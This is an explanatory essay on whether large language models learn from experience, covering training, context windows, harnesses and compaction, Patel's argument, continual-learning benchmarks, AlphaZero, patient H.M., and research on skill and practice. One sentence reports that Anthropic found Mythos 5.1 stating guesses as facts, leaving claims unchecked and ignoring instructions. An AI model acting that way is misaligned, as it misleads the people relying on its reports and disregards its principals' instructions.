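# Whether large language models learn from experience as people do, and whether this limits what they can do

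## How language models are trained and used, and the argument that they cannot learn on the job

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a question or half a contract, it calculates which piece of text is likely to come next, adds that piece, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and companies now use them for programming, drafting, research and much other office work.

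People tend to get better at their work as they do it. An editor in her sixth month avoids mistakes she made in her first, without having gone back to university. A language model's developer trains it, releases it and then leaves it unchanged, so a firm uses the same model in the sixth month as in the first. Some people conclude that such models cannot match human workers until they can learn on the job. Learning on the job means lasting improvement at a task that comes from doing it, after release for a model or after hiring for a person. Researchers use the broader term continual learning for improving over a sequence of experiences while keeping what one learned before.

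Whether the conclusion follows depends a good deal on how developers make these models, and on the software that surrounds them in use.

### Training and release

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with the input text. *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalist's explainer published by Transformer in early 2026, describes how the weights start out random and training gradually adjusts them.

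The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it. For every prediction, the training software computes an error, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3; at 0.5 it is about 0.7. The software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch of text. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the facts that a model can recite as a side effect of learning to predict text.

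After pretraining, the model goes through a second round of training, much of it by reinforcement learning. The model tries a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For example, a model might try many times to repair the same faulty code, with automatic tests scoring each attempt. This is plainly a kind of practice, but it takes place before release and on tasks that the developer chose.

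The developer then stops training the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, gives June 2026 as the date at which the models' knowledge ends. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic tested what it calls the final snapshots, and from then on every customer's request runs through the same weights. As Transformer points out, telling the model that it did a good job does not change them.

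Customers get better models every few months. Anthropic, for example, has followed Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2. But the improvement comes from Anthropic's training, and a firm that switches to the new model will ordinarily have to explain its clients and house style again.

### The context window and the harness

Even if its weights stay fixed, a model can discuss a document it has just received because the document is in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of documentation for programmers, compares the window to a working memory, as distinct from the text that the model trained on. The window holds instructions, messages, documents, search results and the model's own replies. Anthropic's current models have room for a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

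A chat with a language model is a document that gets longer with every turn. Each time, the software sends the whole document through the model again, and the model computes its next reply from that. The reply can therefore draw on earlier turns even though the model itself is stateless, meaning that it starts afresh each time. A system is stateful if it carries something over from earlier tasks, and with today's models the surrounding software does this.

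Engineers call that software the harness. It gives the model tools, stores its notes and controls what enters the context window. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a tutorial from Anthropic, prints the code of a small harness. It sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a request, such as to read a file, and the harness opens the file, adds the contents to the end of the document and sends everything back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool. Commercial harnesses do more, including adding text to the window before the user types anything. In Anthropic's illustration of a session with Claude Code, its programming tool, this text includes general instructions, notes from previous sessions and details of the user's computer.

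Long jobs fill the context window, and the model gets worse at retrieving what is in it well before it is full. The usual remedy is compaction. The harness holds back the user's next message, asks the model to summarize everything so far, and replaces the history with the summary before continuing. OpenAI's *Compaction* documents the same service for that company's models.

### One fact, followed through a working week

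Suppose that a small agency uses a model to draft newsletters, and that one of its clients cannot stand long sentences.

Suppose a copywriter asks a language model for a draft and gets sentences of forty words. The model's weights reflect a great deal of text about short sentences but nothing about her client. She types that the client hates long sentences, which adds a dozen or so tokens to the context window, and the next draft has shorter sentences. This is in-context learning, a change in what a model does because of examples or feedback in its context window, with its weights unchanged. If she also rewrites two paragraphs by hand and pastes them in, they give the model more information than the rule alone, because they show how short the sentences should be and where this client will accept an exception.

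By the afternoon the window is nearly full, and the harness compacts it into a summary. What the model retains then depends on what the summary includes. Isabella He tested compaction on a session in which a model had read eight long reviews about animals used in research on ageing, some 330,000 tokens in all. The summary was 2,783 tokens long, less than one per cent of the original. She searched it for six details and found all three that were central to the task, such as the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three that came from tables in the appendices. This was one run with six questions, and she had picked the obscure details because she expected them to disappear, so the test shows that a summary can lose details but does not measure how often this happens. On that pattern, the rule about long sentences would probably survive Monday afternoon, but the exceptions would be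 more likely to be lost.

If neither the copywriter nor the harness has saved anything when she closes the session on Monday evening, the model starts Tuesday with an empty context window and the same weights, and it writes forty-word sentences again. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. A transcript may still be stored on disk, but it doesn't affect the model until a person or program puts it back into the window.

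Most harnesses now save some information between sessions. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes notes that the model writes for itself when users correct it or state a preference. At the start of each session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to those notes, whichever is less, and the model can open the longer files when a task requires them. So when the copywriter starts a session on Tuesday, the note about the client's dislike of long sentences is loaded from a file on the copywriter's computer into the context window. The note makes short sentences more likely but does not guarantee them, since the model treats it like any other text. A colleague who works on another machine starts without the note, unless somebody has copied the rule into an instruction file that the whole team shares.

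Nothing in this week touched the weights. For the client's taste to end up there, somebody would have to train a model on it.

### Patel's essay

A line in a file is enough to record an instruction such as "no long sentences", but it may not be enough for everything else an experienced copywriter learns about a client. This question underlies Dwarkesh Patel's widely read essay *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner* (2025). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any intellectual work people can. Patel interviews AI researchers for a podcast, and many of his guests expected such systems soon. Some people also held that existing models would transform the economy even if progress stopped, and that large companies were just slow to adopt them. By June 2025 Patel had spent, by his own estimate, over a hundred hours building small tools with language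 models for his production work, and he had come to disagree with both views.

He had asked the models to turn automatic transcripts into readable prose, pick out clips worth posting, and write essays with him passage by passage. These were short, self-contained tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model better than almost anything else. He rated the results five out of ten, but it bothered him more that they did not improve. He could rewrite his instructions, but he could not give the models general feedback to work on, as he could with a new employee. He argued that people are useful less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and collect small improvements as they practise.

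He illustrated what was missing with an imaginary way of teaching the saxophone. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening, and adjusting. Suppose instead that each pupil gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the pupil away and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice. The notes get longer and better with every failure, but no pupil learns the saxophone. Each pupil stands for a new session with a model, and the notes stand for the prompt.

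The comparison is vivid but slightly unfair, because playing the saxophone is a physical skill and because a pupil who has never touched the instrument is a poor stand-in for a system already trained on most of the world's written advice about prose. It does isolate tacit knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. Notes can convey what a worker learns on the job if most of it resembles the rule about long sentences, but not if most of it is tacit.

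Patel anticipated the reply that reinforcement learning could supply the practice. He answered that his own editors had become extremely good without anyone building a special training course for each part of their work. They had noticed many small things for themselves and thought about what his audience liked. A cleverer model might one day invent its own exercises from a few words of feedback, but he thought this sounded very hard and doubted that it would carry over to every sort of task. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), he pointed to the companies that build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. He argued that this advance preparation would be pointless if developers were really close to a system that learns as people do.

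He also granted that models do learn within a session. When he co-wrote an essay with one, he would find the first few paragraphs bad, replace one with his own version, and notice that the later suggestions improved. But what the model had learned was lost by the end of the session. He thought compaction was a fragile remedy outside programming and an imperfect one within it. Claude Code would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

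On this basis, he predicted that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. Two researchers at Anthropic had told him that white-collar work would be automated within five years even in that case. He gave even odds that an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that one could learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person in any white-collar work by 2032. His test for the second was whether an AI video editor would, after six months, understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. He did not consider 2032 far off, since the first GPT model had appeared only seven years before he wrote. He expected such an AI to have enormous consequences, because copies of it could work in different jobs and pool what they learned.

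The essay's evidence is one careful user's experience with the models of early 2025, which he judged himself. Part of it is out of date. Current Claude models have a context window five times as large as the ones he used, and harnesses now save a user's preferences without being asked, so a stated preference can last beyond the session. Neither change resolves his doubt about how much of an editor's skill fits into a written summary. Others in the field disagree about how serious the problem is. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that August that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel on Patel's podcast several months after the essay. The blogger thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thought that better use of examples and tools would fix much of what Patel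 complained about.

### The argument in four steps

Without the podcast and the saxophone, the reasoning goes like this:

1. People owe their skill at work largely to practice in that work.
2. Released models do not learn from their work in a comparable way.
3. Nothing else that models have makes up for it.
4. So there is human work that models cannot do at a human level.

The first step in the argument is a claim about people, that they become good at their jobs largely through practice. Psychologists were studying this claim long before language models existed. If schooling, talent or general knowledge explains most of the difference between a good editor and a poor one, then a system's lack of practice is less of a disadvantage than Patel supposed. It also matters how long people keep improving with practice. If people master a job in two weeks, a learner has little time to overtake a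 colleague who starts out competent but never improves.

The second step depends on the word "comparable". The copywriter's model behaved differently after her remark, and did so again the next day with a saved note, even though its weights were fixed. The argument therefore has to show that such changes are too small, too short-lived or too narrow to compare with what a person gains from six months in a job. Researchers can measure this by having a system work through a series of tasks and comparing its score with its score on the same tasks without the earlier experience.

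The first two steps lead to the conclusion only if the third is also true, that nothing makes up for a model's inability to learn on the job. A pocket calculator, for example, learns nothing from its work but is better at arithmetic than any accountant, because its makers built in everything it needs. The third step is the hardest to defend, because many things might compensate. A model might make up for missing practice with wide reading, practice before release, a million tokens of documents about the job, or the speed to make fifty attempts while a person makes one. Patel accepted that on many tasks a model may start above the average person, but objected that it then stays at that level. This objection is decisive only in jobs where an experienced person ends up better than the model.

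The fourth step, as worded, would be true if there were even one job that models could not do for lack of practice, whereas Patel's forecast about white-collar employment requires many such jobs. Poor performance at a job is not enough to establish the step, because models may fall short for other reasons. Anthropic wrote in September that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing its research staff. The faults it listed included stating guesses as facts, leaving important claims unchecked, ignoring instructions and repeating actions that were not working. Only the last looks much like a failure to learn from experience, and even that failure occurs within a single task. The argument's conclusion is about work and does not address whether such learning matters for consciousness.

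People who accept the argument also differ over which systems it covers. In its weakest form, it applies only to the models and harnesses now on sale, which it holds cannot do certain jobs at a human level. A new product that did those jobs at that level would refute this claim. One could appear soon, and it might need only a better harness around an existing model.

On a stronger reading, the argument is that language models as a type cannot learn on the job. Patel leaned toward this view because he saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into such models, but he still gave it even odds within seven years. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, holds the view more firmly. But developers choose to fix the weights at release, and the same software that adjusted them in August could adjust them in October. Developers have reasons to hold back. Training a network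 on something new can wipe out earlier abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and users could deliberately corrupt a model that changed with every piece of feedback. To establish the stronger reading, someone would have to show that better engineering cannot overcome these obstacles in any language model.

The four steps do not support the strongest reading of the argument, that no machine could reach human skill at work by learning. Reinforcement learning is already evidence against any general claim that machines cannot improve by trying. Patel also assumes the strongest reading is false when he bets on 2032.

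## What counts as learning from experience

A new employee who wrote shorter sentences after one complaint, and still did so the next day, would have learned something. Whether the copywriter's model, with its saved note, learned anything depends partly on whether the learner is the fixed model alone or the model together with its files, and partly on how strictly we define learning.

### Weights, stored state and experience

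Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, give a definition that covers both. Their paper presents a test in which AI systems work through series of connected professional assignments. They describe a learner by two quantities. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for its weights, and s stands for whatever it keeps outside them, such as notes, saved procedures and records of earlier cases. Experience, e, consists of what the system did, what happened as a result, and any feedback, scores or examples that somebody supplied. An update rule U turns all this into a new θ and a new s:

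(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

The subscript n counts updates rather than tasks, so one task may involve several updates. In the paper, U also has a subscript, because a system can change how it learns. For example, if a model adds a line to its own instructions telling it to check two old newsletters before recording a client's preference, it will take different notes from then on.

The formula sorts the events of the copywriter's week, along with two that did not happen:

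| Event | Weights θ | Stored state s |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody trains the model on the client's newsletters | change | may stay the same |
| The copywriter's remark enters the context window | stay the same | changes until the session ends |
| The harness compacts the session | stay the same | changes, and may lose detail |
| The model saves a note about long sentences | stay the same | changes until somebody edits or deletes the note |
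| The model writes fifty drafts, and the harness sends her the best and saves nothing | stay the same | stays the same |

For a model with fixed weights, the rule reduces to U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′), where s′ is the new stored state. Current products work this way. A stateless model ends each task with the same weights θ and stored state s it began with.

Zhao and colleagues also require that the updates be meant to improve later performance and preserve useful earlier abilities. Without this requirement, a harness that logged every keystroke would count as learning, because logging changes s, even if it made the next newsletter no better. Learning from experience is then a change in θ or s that experience causes and that makes the learner better at later tasks.

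Learning from experience should not be defined as a change in the weights, though some people will feel that nothing else counts. That definition would make the second step of the argument true of every model with fixed weights, however it performs. An employer wants to know whether the work gets better. Notes may never be able to do as much as changes in the weights, but we would have to test models to find that out.

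### Ability, recall and search

A good score is often no evidence of learning, because the system could have scored as well on its first day. Most tests of language models measure only the score, not whether it improves with experience. Evaluators give the model one problem, start it afresh, give it the next, and report the percentage it solved. A model that writes good newsletters nine times out of ten in both January and June has not visibly learned anything in between. An employee who improved from four out of ten to seven over the same period has visibly learned, even though she still writes good newsletters less often than the model.

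Remembering counts as learning when it improves later work. Several memory tests have a model read a long conversation and answer questions about it. Zhao and colleagues object that these tests don't measure whether what the model retained helps it do later tasks better. A copywriter could remember every message in which her client asked for short sentences and still write forty-word ones. But an analyst who remembers that a database column labelled "vrf" marks verified purchases has learned something, because she will need fewer searches to answer the next question about them.

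A system that searches by writing fifty drafts and picking the best will usually beat one that writes a single draft, but if it keeps nothing from the search, it will need another fifty drafts next week. If the harness records why the winning draft won, the system's stored state changes and the search becomes a source of experience.

*Continual Learning Exam* put each system through the whole test twice. In one run, the system could submit each assignment only once. In the other, after a failure, it received feedback on the category of requirement it had missed and could revise and resubmit. A higher score in the run with resubmissions might come from the feedback, the extra attempt, or lessons kept from earlier assignments. The paper acknowledges that isolating the effect of those lessons would require a matching run in which the harness returned to its initial state before every task.

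### Gain

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built their test around such a run. Each system goes through a series of related tasks twice. In the stateful run it may carry over whatever it likes. In the stateless run the evaluators wipe everything between one task and the next. If r is the score on a task, the gain on task t is

gₜ = rₜ(stateful) − rₜ(stateless)

The runs with and without earlier experience contain the same task, so its difficulty cancels out. Suppose a system scores 0.8 on its third newsletter and 0.5 on its fourth, which has a harder brief. If the same system scores 0.3 on the fourth without having done the earlier ones, then experience raised its score by 0.2, even though its scores fell from the third newsletter to the fourth.

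To compare tasks with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement that the system had:

normalized gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Here the stateful and stateless scores are averages over the series. If a perfect score is 1.0, a system that averages 0.55 with its experience and 0.40 without it has a gain of 0.15. The largest possible gain is 0.60, so its normalized gain is 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

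A much stronger model might average 0.90 in both runs. Its gain and normalized gain would both be zero. It would write far better newsletters than the first system, but none of that advantage would come from having written newsletters for this client. A ranking by score would put it first, and a reader might easily mistake it for the better learner.

Gain can also be negative. If out-of-date notes pull the first system down from 0.40 to 0.34, its normalized gain is −0.10.

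The division magnifies small improvements near the top of the scale. A system that goes from 0.90 to 0.925 also has a normalized gain of 0.25, with a sixth of the raw improvement. That is defensible, since the last few points are often the hardest. But if a system starts at 0.98, a chance improvement of 0.01 gives it a normalized gain of 0.5. Models vary from run to run, so a single pair of runs would be poor evidence in such a case. Asawa and colleagues averaged five runs of each series.

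A weak system can also look impressive when judged by gain, because it starts out badly and then improves. Asawa conceded this in a talk, transcribed as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), and his team therefore reports scores and costs alongside gain. An agency with a newsletter due on Friday should prefer the model at 0.90 to the one that climbed to 0.55. It might choose differently for a ten-year contract if it had reason to think the second model would keep improving.

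Asawa and colleagues note a precedent for the measure in education. Richard Hake's 1998 survey of some six thousand physics students compared test results before and after a course. Teachers cannot wipe a student's memory, so they have to use the earlier result in place of the stateless run, and the difference also includes anything the student learned outside the course that term. Engineers can reset software exactly, which makes learning easier to measure in a program than in a person.

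### Four tests

A normalized gain of 0.25 might come from one saved fact that shortens forty nearly identical tasks, or from an understanding of what a client likes. Four further tests help determine whether a model's learning is comparable to an employee's.

1. Does the improvement last?
2. Does it carry over to new cases?
3. How much experience does it take?
4. Who decides what to learn?

An improvement can be lost when the session ends or when later experience displaces it. Displacement in a neural network is called catastrophic forgetting, and in a file of notes it happens when new entries overwrite or crowd out old ones. Researchers use "stability" for the ability to keep old learning and "plasticity" for the ability to take in new learning, and a system can have one without the other. Asawa and colleagues measure the two separately by changing the conditions partway through a series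 of tasks, for instance by renaming the tables in a database. The gain on the first task after the change, before the system has had any feedback on the new conditions, shows how much old knowledge it can still use. The gain on later tasks shows how well it adapts.

The second test rules out systems that only store past work. A system that saved Monday's approved newsletter and sent it again on Thursday would pass the first test but be useless. The copywriter wants a correction to one newsletter to improve a different one. This can happen only if the tasks have something in common. In the Snorkel AI talk, Asawa said that people often asked him why he did not string together problems from a mathematics competition. He replied that such problems share no structure, so solving the first would probably not help anyone much with the second. Zero gain on such a series would therefore not be evidence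 that a system learns poorly.

In that talk, Asawa defines continual learning as "sample-efficient online learning that's stable over long horizons". A sample-efficient learner needs little experience, and an online one learns as the experience arrives. Sample efficiency matters at work because experience is scarce. A client will switch agencies long before correcting the same mistake five hundred times. But experience can be measured in hours as well as attempts, and a program that needs fifty attempts where a person needs one may still finish first if nobody has to sit through them.

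For the fourth test, Zhao and colleagues offer a scale of five tiers, each including the ones below it. On the lowest tier, rules fixed in advance determine what the system learns from, when it updates and what it keeps. On the second, the system makes these decisions itself, for goals that others set and within one family of tasks. On the third, it can do so in an unfamiliar field without anyone designing a new procedure. The top two tiers concern research. A system on the fourth plans its own investigations of a problem that others set, and a system on the fifth also chooses the problems.

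The paper places products such as Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, on tier one with the beginnings of tier two, because developers decide how the system stores information and the model has some choice over what to store. Patel's video editors, who noticed for themselves what his audience liked, are on at least tier two. An editor who moves from podcasts to newsletters and works out the new job without help is on tier three. Few jobs require tier five, so a model could match most employees on this test without reaching it.

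Something can fail any of the four tests and still count as a learner. People forget, fail to apply what they know, need to be told things many times, and take courses that somebody else chose. The tests are for comparing learners, and they are most useful where intuition gives no clear answer.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at chess in 2017. Its developers gave it the rules and a network with random weights, and it then played 44 million games against itself. Before each move it searched through possible continuations, and the training software kept adjusting the weights so that the network got better at predicting which moves the search would favour and who would win. The developers then stopped adjusting the weights, and the program beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the day, in matches.

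During training, AlphaZero learned from experience on any reasonable definition. It took in games as e and kept what its searches found, θ changed, and its play improved. It did not learn from experience during the matches. It still searched before every move in much the same way, but it kept none of the results after the game, so neither θ nor s changed from one game to the next.

So the frozen AlphaZero has learned from experience but no longer does. It cannot improve over a series of match games, although it plays better than any person. On the four tests, its earlier learning has lasted perfectly. That learning carries over to positions it had not seen in training but not to other games, and DeepMind trained a separate network for Go. It needed far more games than a person could play, since someone who played ten a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The developers chose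 the game and the update rule, but the program generated its own practice games by playing against itself, so its opponent always improved as fast as it did.

A language model without notes starts every session with only what it learned before release. Learning before release was enough for AlphaZero because the rules of chess are the same for every opponent, whereas a language model's clients differ.

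### The patient H.M.

In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of a 27-year-old American, known in the scientific literature as H.M., to control his epilepsy. H.M. kept his intelligence and could hold a conversation, but he forgot daily events almost as fast as they occurred. The psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace the outline of a star while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror, which everybody finds awkward at first. Squire (2009) recounts in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience* that H.M. learned the skill within ten trials and kept it over three days, but at the end he did not remember doing the task before.

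Later studies found similar learning in other patients. In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*, Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) found that patients with Alzheimer's disease or amnesia learned mirror tracing as well as healthy people did and transferred the skill normally to a different pattern. They also found that H.M. could keep the skill for a year. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 people with amnesia on rotor pursuit, in which one tries to keep a pointer on a moving target, and all 28 learned normally. But Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) found that H.M. could retain a maze only if it had few enough turns to hold in mind at once, and that he learned even such short mazes extremely slowly.

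Findings like these led psychologists to distinguish declarative memory, the conscious knowledge of facts and events, from procedural memory, which builds up gradually and shows in performance. H.M. had largely lost the ability to form new declarative memories but could still form procedural ones.

Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, think that people have concluded too much from H.M.'s case. H.M. needed to hear the instructions again every time. They cite an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park in which patients with amnesia learned to use unfamiliar tools, but they too improved from day to day only if someone explained the tool again each day. We would not call a tennis player skilled if she had to be told during the match what a racket is for. In their view, H.M. gained precision in a movement, but a full skill also requires knowing what to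 do.

This is a fair point about skill, but the finding still holds. H.M. received instructions on the first day as well as the third, so the instructions by themselves cannot explain why he did better on the third. The objection does explain why someone who learned only in this way could not manage an office job, since a colleague would have to explain the job to them again every morning.

In terms of the formula, practice changed H.M.'s θ and left almost nothing in s. The comparison is rough, because a brain stores both kinds of memory in its own tissue and has no separate file of notes. Still, a patient like H.M. keeps the manual skill he gains from practice, while a model with fixed weights does not keep even that kind of learning, a difference that the popular comparison of language models to patients with amnesia misses. A model with notes is close to the opposite of H.M., because it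 can look up what the client said on Monday but practice has not changed its weights.

### A worker with a diary

Suppose a copywriter wakes every morning with her mind as it was on the day she joined the agency. She keeps her education and all her earlier experience but remembers nothing of her time in the job. Unlike H.M., she also loses the skills she has practised there. Each evening she writes down what she thinks she will need, and each morning she reads it.

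Zhao and colleagues treat a record stored in an application as part of the environment, but a summary that the harness has brought into the context window as part of the system's own state. By analogy, an old diary in the agency's archive is part of the world, while the pages she reads every morning as part of how she works belong to the system's state. The agency employs her and the diary together. If the newsletters are better in June than in January because of what happened in between, then the two together have learned from experience, even if only the diary has accumulated knowledge.

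Her learning lasts as long as the diary does. It can be very fast, since she can write a rule after a single complaint, whereas H.M. needed several trials to learn mirror drawing. Each evening she chooses what to record, but she can choose only from what she has noticed, and she has to guess what will matter later. She can apply the rule about long sentences to every newsletter. Her sense of when this client will accept a long sentence is harder to write down. She can paste in examples, but then she has to work out again each morning what they have in common. After a year the diary will be too long to read before work, so she will have to summarize it and lose some of the detail.

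Of the three cases, the model with notes most resembles her. It starts each session with the same weights and reads a file before it begins work. Like AlphaZero, it has been trained at length, and the file is its only way to add to that training from one session to the next. It reads much faster than she can, and a thousand copies of it can share one file. But she gets some practice during the day, while the model's weights stay the same even within a session, so whatever it picks up there has to fit into the context window.

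## How people become skilled through practice

The first step of the argument is that people become skilled at their work largely by practicing it. This is most plausible for tacit knowledge, such as the copywriter's sense of when her client will accept a long sentence. Philosophers have argued since the 1940s about whether such knowledge differs from knowledge of facts. Psychologists have measured how much people improve with practice, and how far practice explains why some people are better than others.

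### Knowing how and knowing that

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, first in a 1945 lecture and then in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In the lecture he imagined a clever chess player who gives all his rules and maxims to a stupid one. The stupid player might memorize and agree with them all and still play stupidly, because he does not see when a maxim applies. Patel's saxophone pupils, whose notes keep getting longer, are in much the same position.

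Ryle argued against the view that acting intelligently means considering a fact and then acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* reconstructs one of his objections as the contemplation argument. Suppose an editor can cut a sentence well only if she first considers the right rule about sentences. She can also pick rules well or badly, so to pick well she would first have to consider a rule about picking rules, and before that another, and she would never cut the sentence. Since editors do cut sentences, people must be able to do some things intelligently without considering a fact first. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is an ability rather than knowledge of facts.

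The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term tacit knowledge. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, we can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. His best-known example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist stays upright by steering in the direction of the fall. Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the curvature of the turn must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who memorized it would still fall off.

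But Polanyi did state the rule. A beginner cannot use it because she cannot measure her lean and calculate the correction in a fraction of a second, whereas engineers have built machines that balance by computing similar corrections. So knowledge can be tacit because nobody can state it, or only because people react too slowly to use the statement. It is not obvious which is true of a client's taste in sentences.

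In *Knowing How*, Stanley and Williamson (2001) revived intellectualism, the view that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, which Ryle had attacked. (Stanley later argued, with Krakauer, that H.M. had not acquired a full skill.) One of their arguments comes from grammar. Someone who knows where to find a bicycle knows a fact about a place, and someone who knows when to leave knows a fact about a time. "She knows how to ride" has the same construction, so it should mean that, for some way of riding, she knows that this is a way for her to ride.

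The course notes *Stanley and Williamson* explain that the two philosophers' answer to the regress depends on what "considering a fact" means. If it means a deliberate act, people constantly use facts without considering them, as when someone turns a doorknob without telling herself that this opens doors. If it means something that happens in the mind on its own, it takes no know-how, and the regress never starts. Philosophers remain divided. Noë (2005) replied in *Against intellectualism* that Stanley and Williamson had given no reason to take their thesis seriously, and *Problems with Intellectualism* disputes Stanley's later suggestion that automatic mechanisms apply the facts.

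Even if intellectualism is right, and people can write facts down, it does not follow that a good enough manual could teach any skill. Suppose someone who cannot ride watches a friend cycle past and thinks, correctly, "that is a way for me to ride a bicycle." She knows the relevant fact but will still fall off. Stanley and Williamson accept this, and say that the friend knows the same fact under a "practical mode of presentation", roughly in a form that can guide the friend's own movements. Reading may not supply that form. According to *Ryle, Stanley, Bach* (2012), a blog post about a review of Stanley's book on the subject, Stanley also holds that learning to do something better need not involve learning a new fact. If so, an editor could improve for years and have nothing to add to her notes. Ryle, who opposed intellectualism, did not deny that instruction helps. We cannot work out from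 either theory how much of an editor's skill a manual could teach, and the only way to find out is to give people the manual and see how well they edit.

### The five stages of Dreyfus and Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, tried to describe how a learner goes from following a manual to no longer needing one. The US Air Force funded their work, and *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1980) takes many of its examples from flying.

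| Stage | What the learner goes by | A pilot at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Rules about features that anyone can recognize without experience | Reads the instruments and moves the controls accordingly |
| Competence | Patterns learned from real cases, with guidelines for each | Recognizes that the plane is too high on its approach or close to a stall |
| Proficiency | A view of the whole situation, in which some patterns matter and others do not, plus memorized maxims | Attends to height and alignment while landing and ignores the ground beyond the runway |
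| Expertise | A response that comes with recognizing the situation | Feels that she is flying, not that she is operating a plane |
| Mastery | The same, without monitoring herself | Is at times wholly absorbed and flies better than usual |

*The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) summarizes a version of the model in which the second stage is "advanced beginner", the third is competence and the last is expertise.

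A novice copywriter counts the words in each sentence. After some months she can tell when a paragraph drags, and later she changes it without first thinking of a rule. Her supervisor could give her advice at every stage except the last two, though the advice relies more and more on her experience. "Cut where it drags" is useless to someone who can't tell when a paragraph drags. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought that a teacher cannot convey such a pattern by listing its features and has to point to clear examples. If they are right, before-and-after paragraphs should teach a newcomer more than rules.

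Their evidence consists mostly of what performers told others about themselves. They used an ethnographer's account of learning to improvise jazz, interviews with pilots, and instruction manuals. They distrusted laboratory experiments because they thought people behave differently in artificial settings, but they cited a few. In one, psychologists asked 24 people which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Seven people got it right when the cards had letters and numbers on them. When the cards were envelopes and the rule was about postage on sealed letters, 22 did, although the logic was the same. Richard Griggs and James Cox later gave the postal version to students in Florida, who had no experience of such a rule, and found no benefit. But most of the students solved the puzzle when the rule was about the legal drinking age.

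This is good evidence that people reason better about familiar situations, but not that experts have stopped using rules, since an expert might apply rules too quickly to notice them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus granted that no argument in principle ruled this out. They also called instruction "far more efficient" than trial and error, and wrote that a chess player can become an expert through real games or through close study of positions. On their account, skill requires a great many concrete cases, but the learner doesn't have to encounter them on the job.

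### How fast people improve

When people repeat a task, they get faster in a fairly regular way. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists described the pattern with the power law of practice:

T = a·N^(−b)

T is the time taken on attempt N, a is the time for the first attempt, and b measures how steeply the time falls. If someone needs 10 minutes at first and b is 0.3, she needs about 5 minutes on the 10th attempt and 2.5 on the 100th. Her time doesn't halve again until about the 1,000th.

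Suppose she has a colleague who never improves. If he always takes four minutes, she overtakes him on about her 22nd attempt. If he takes two minutes, she needs about 214 attempts, and if he takes one minute, more than 2,100. Each time his time is halved, she needs about ten times as many attempts to catch up.

The improvement can continue for years. In 1959 the British psychologist Edward Crossman reported that women making cigars in a factory kept getting faster for about two years and some three million cigars, by which point they were working almost as fast as their machines allowed.

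Psychologists no longer agree that the curve is a power law. Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort (2000), in *The Power Law Repealed*, pointed out that most of the evidence came from averages over many people. They fitted curves to 7,910 separate learning series from 475 people, and in unaveraged data an exponential curve did better:

T = c + a·e^(−rN)

Here c is the person's best possible time, a sets how far above it she begins, and r is her rate of learning. With an exponential curve, the gap between her current time and her best possible time shrinks by the same proportion on every attempt, while with a power law that proportion gets smaller as she practices.

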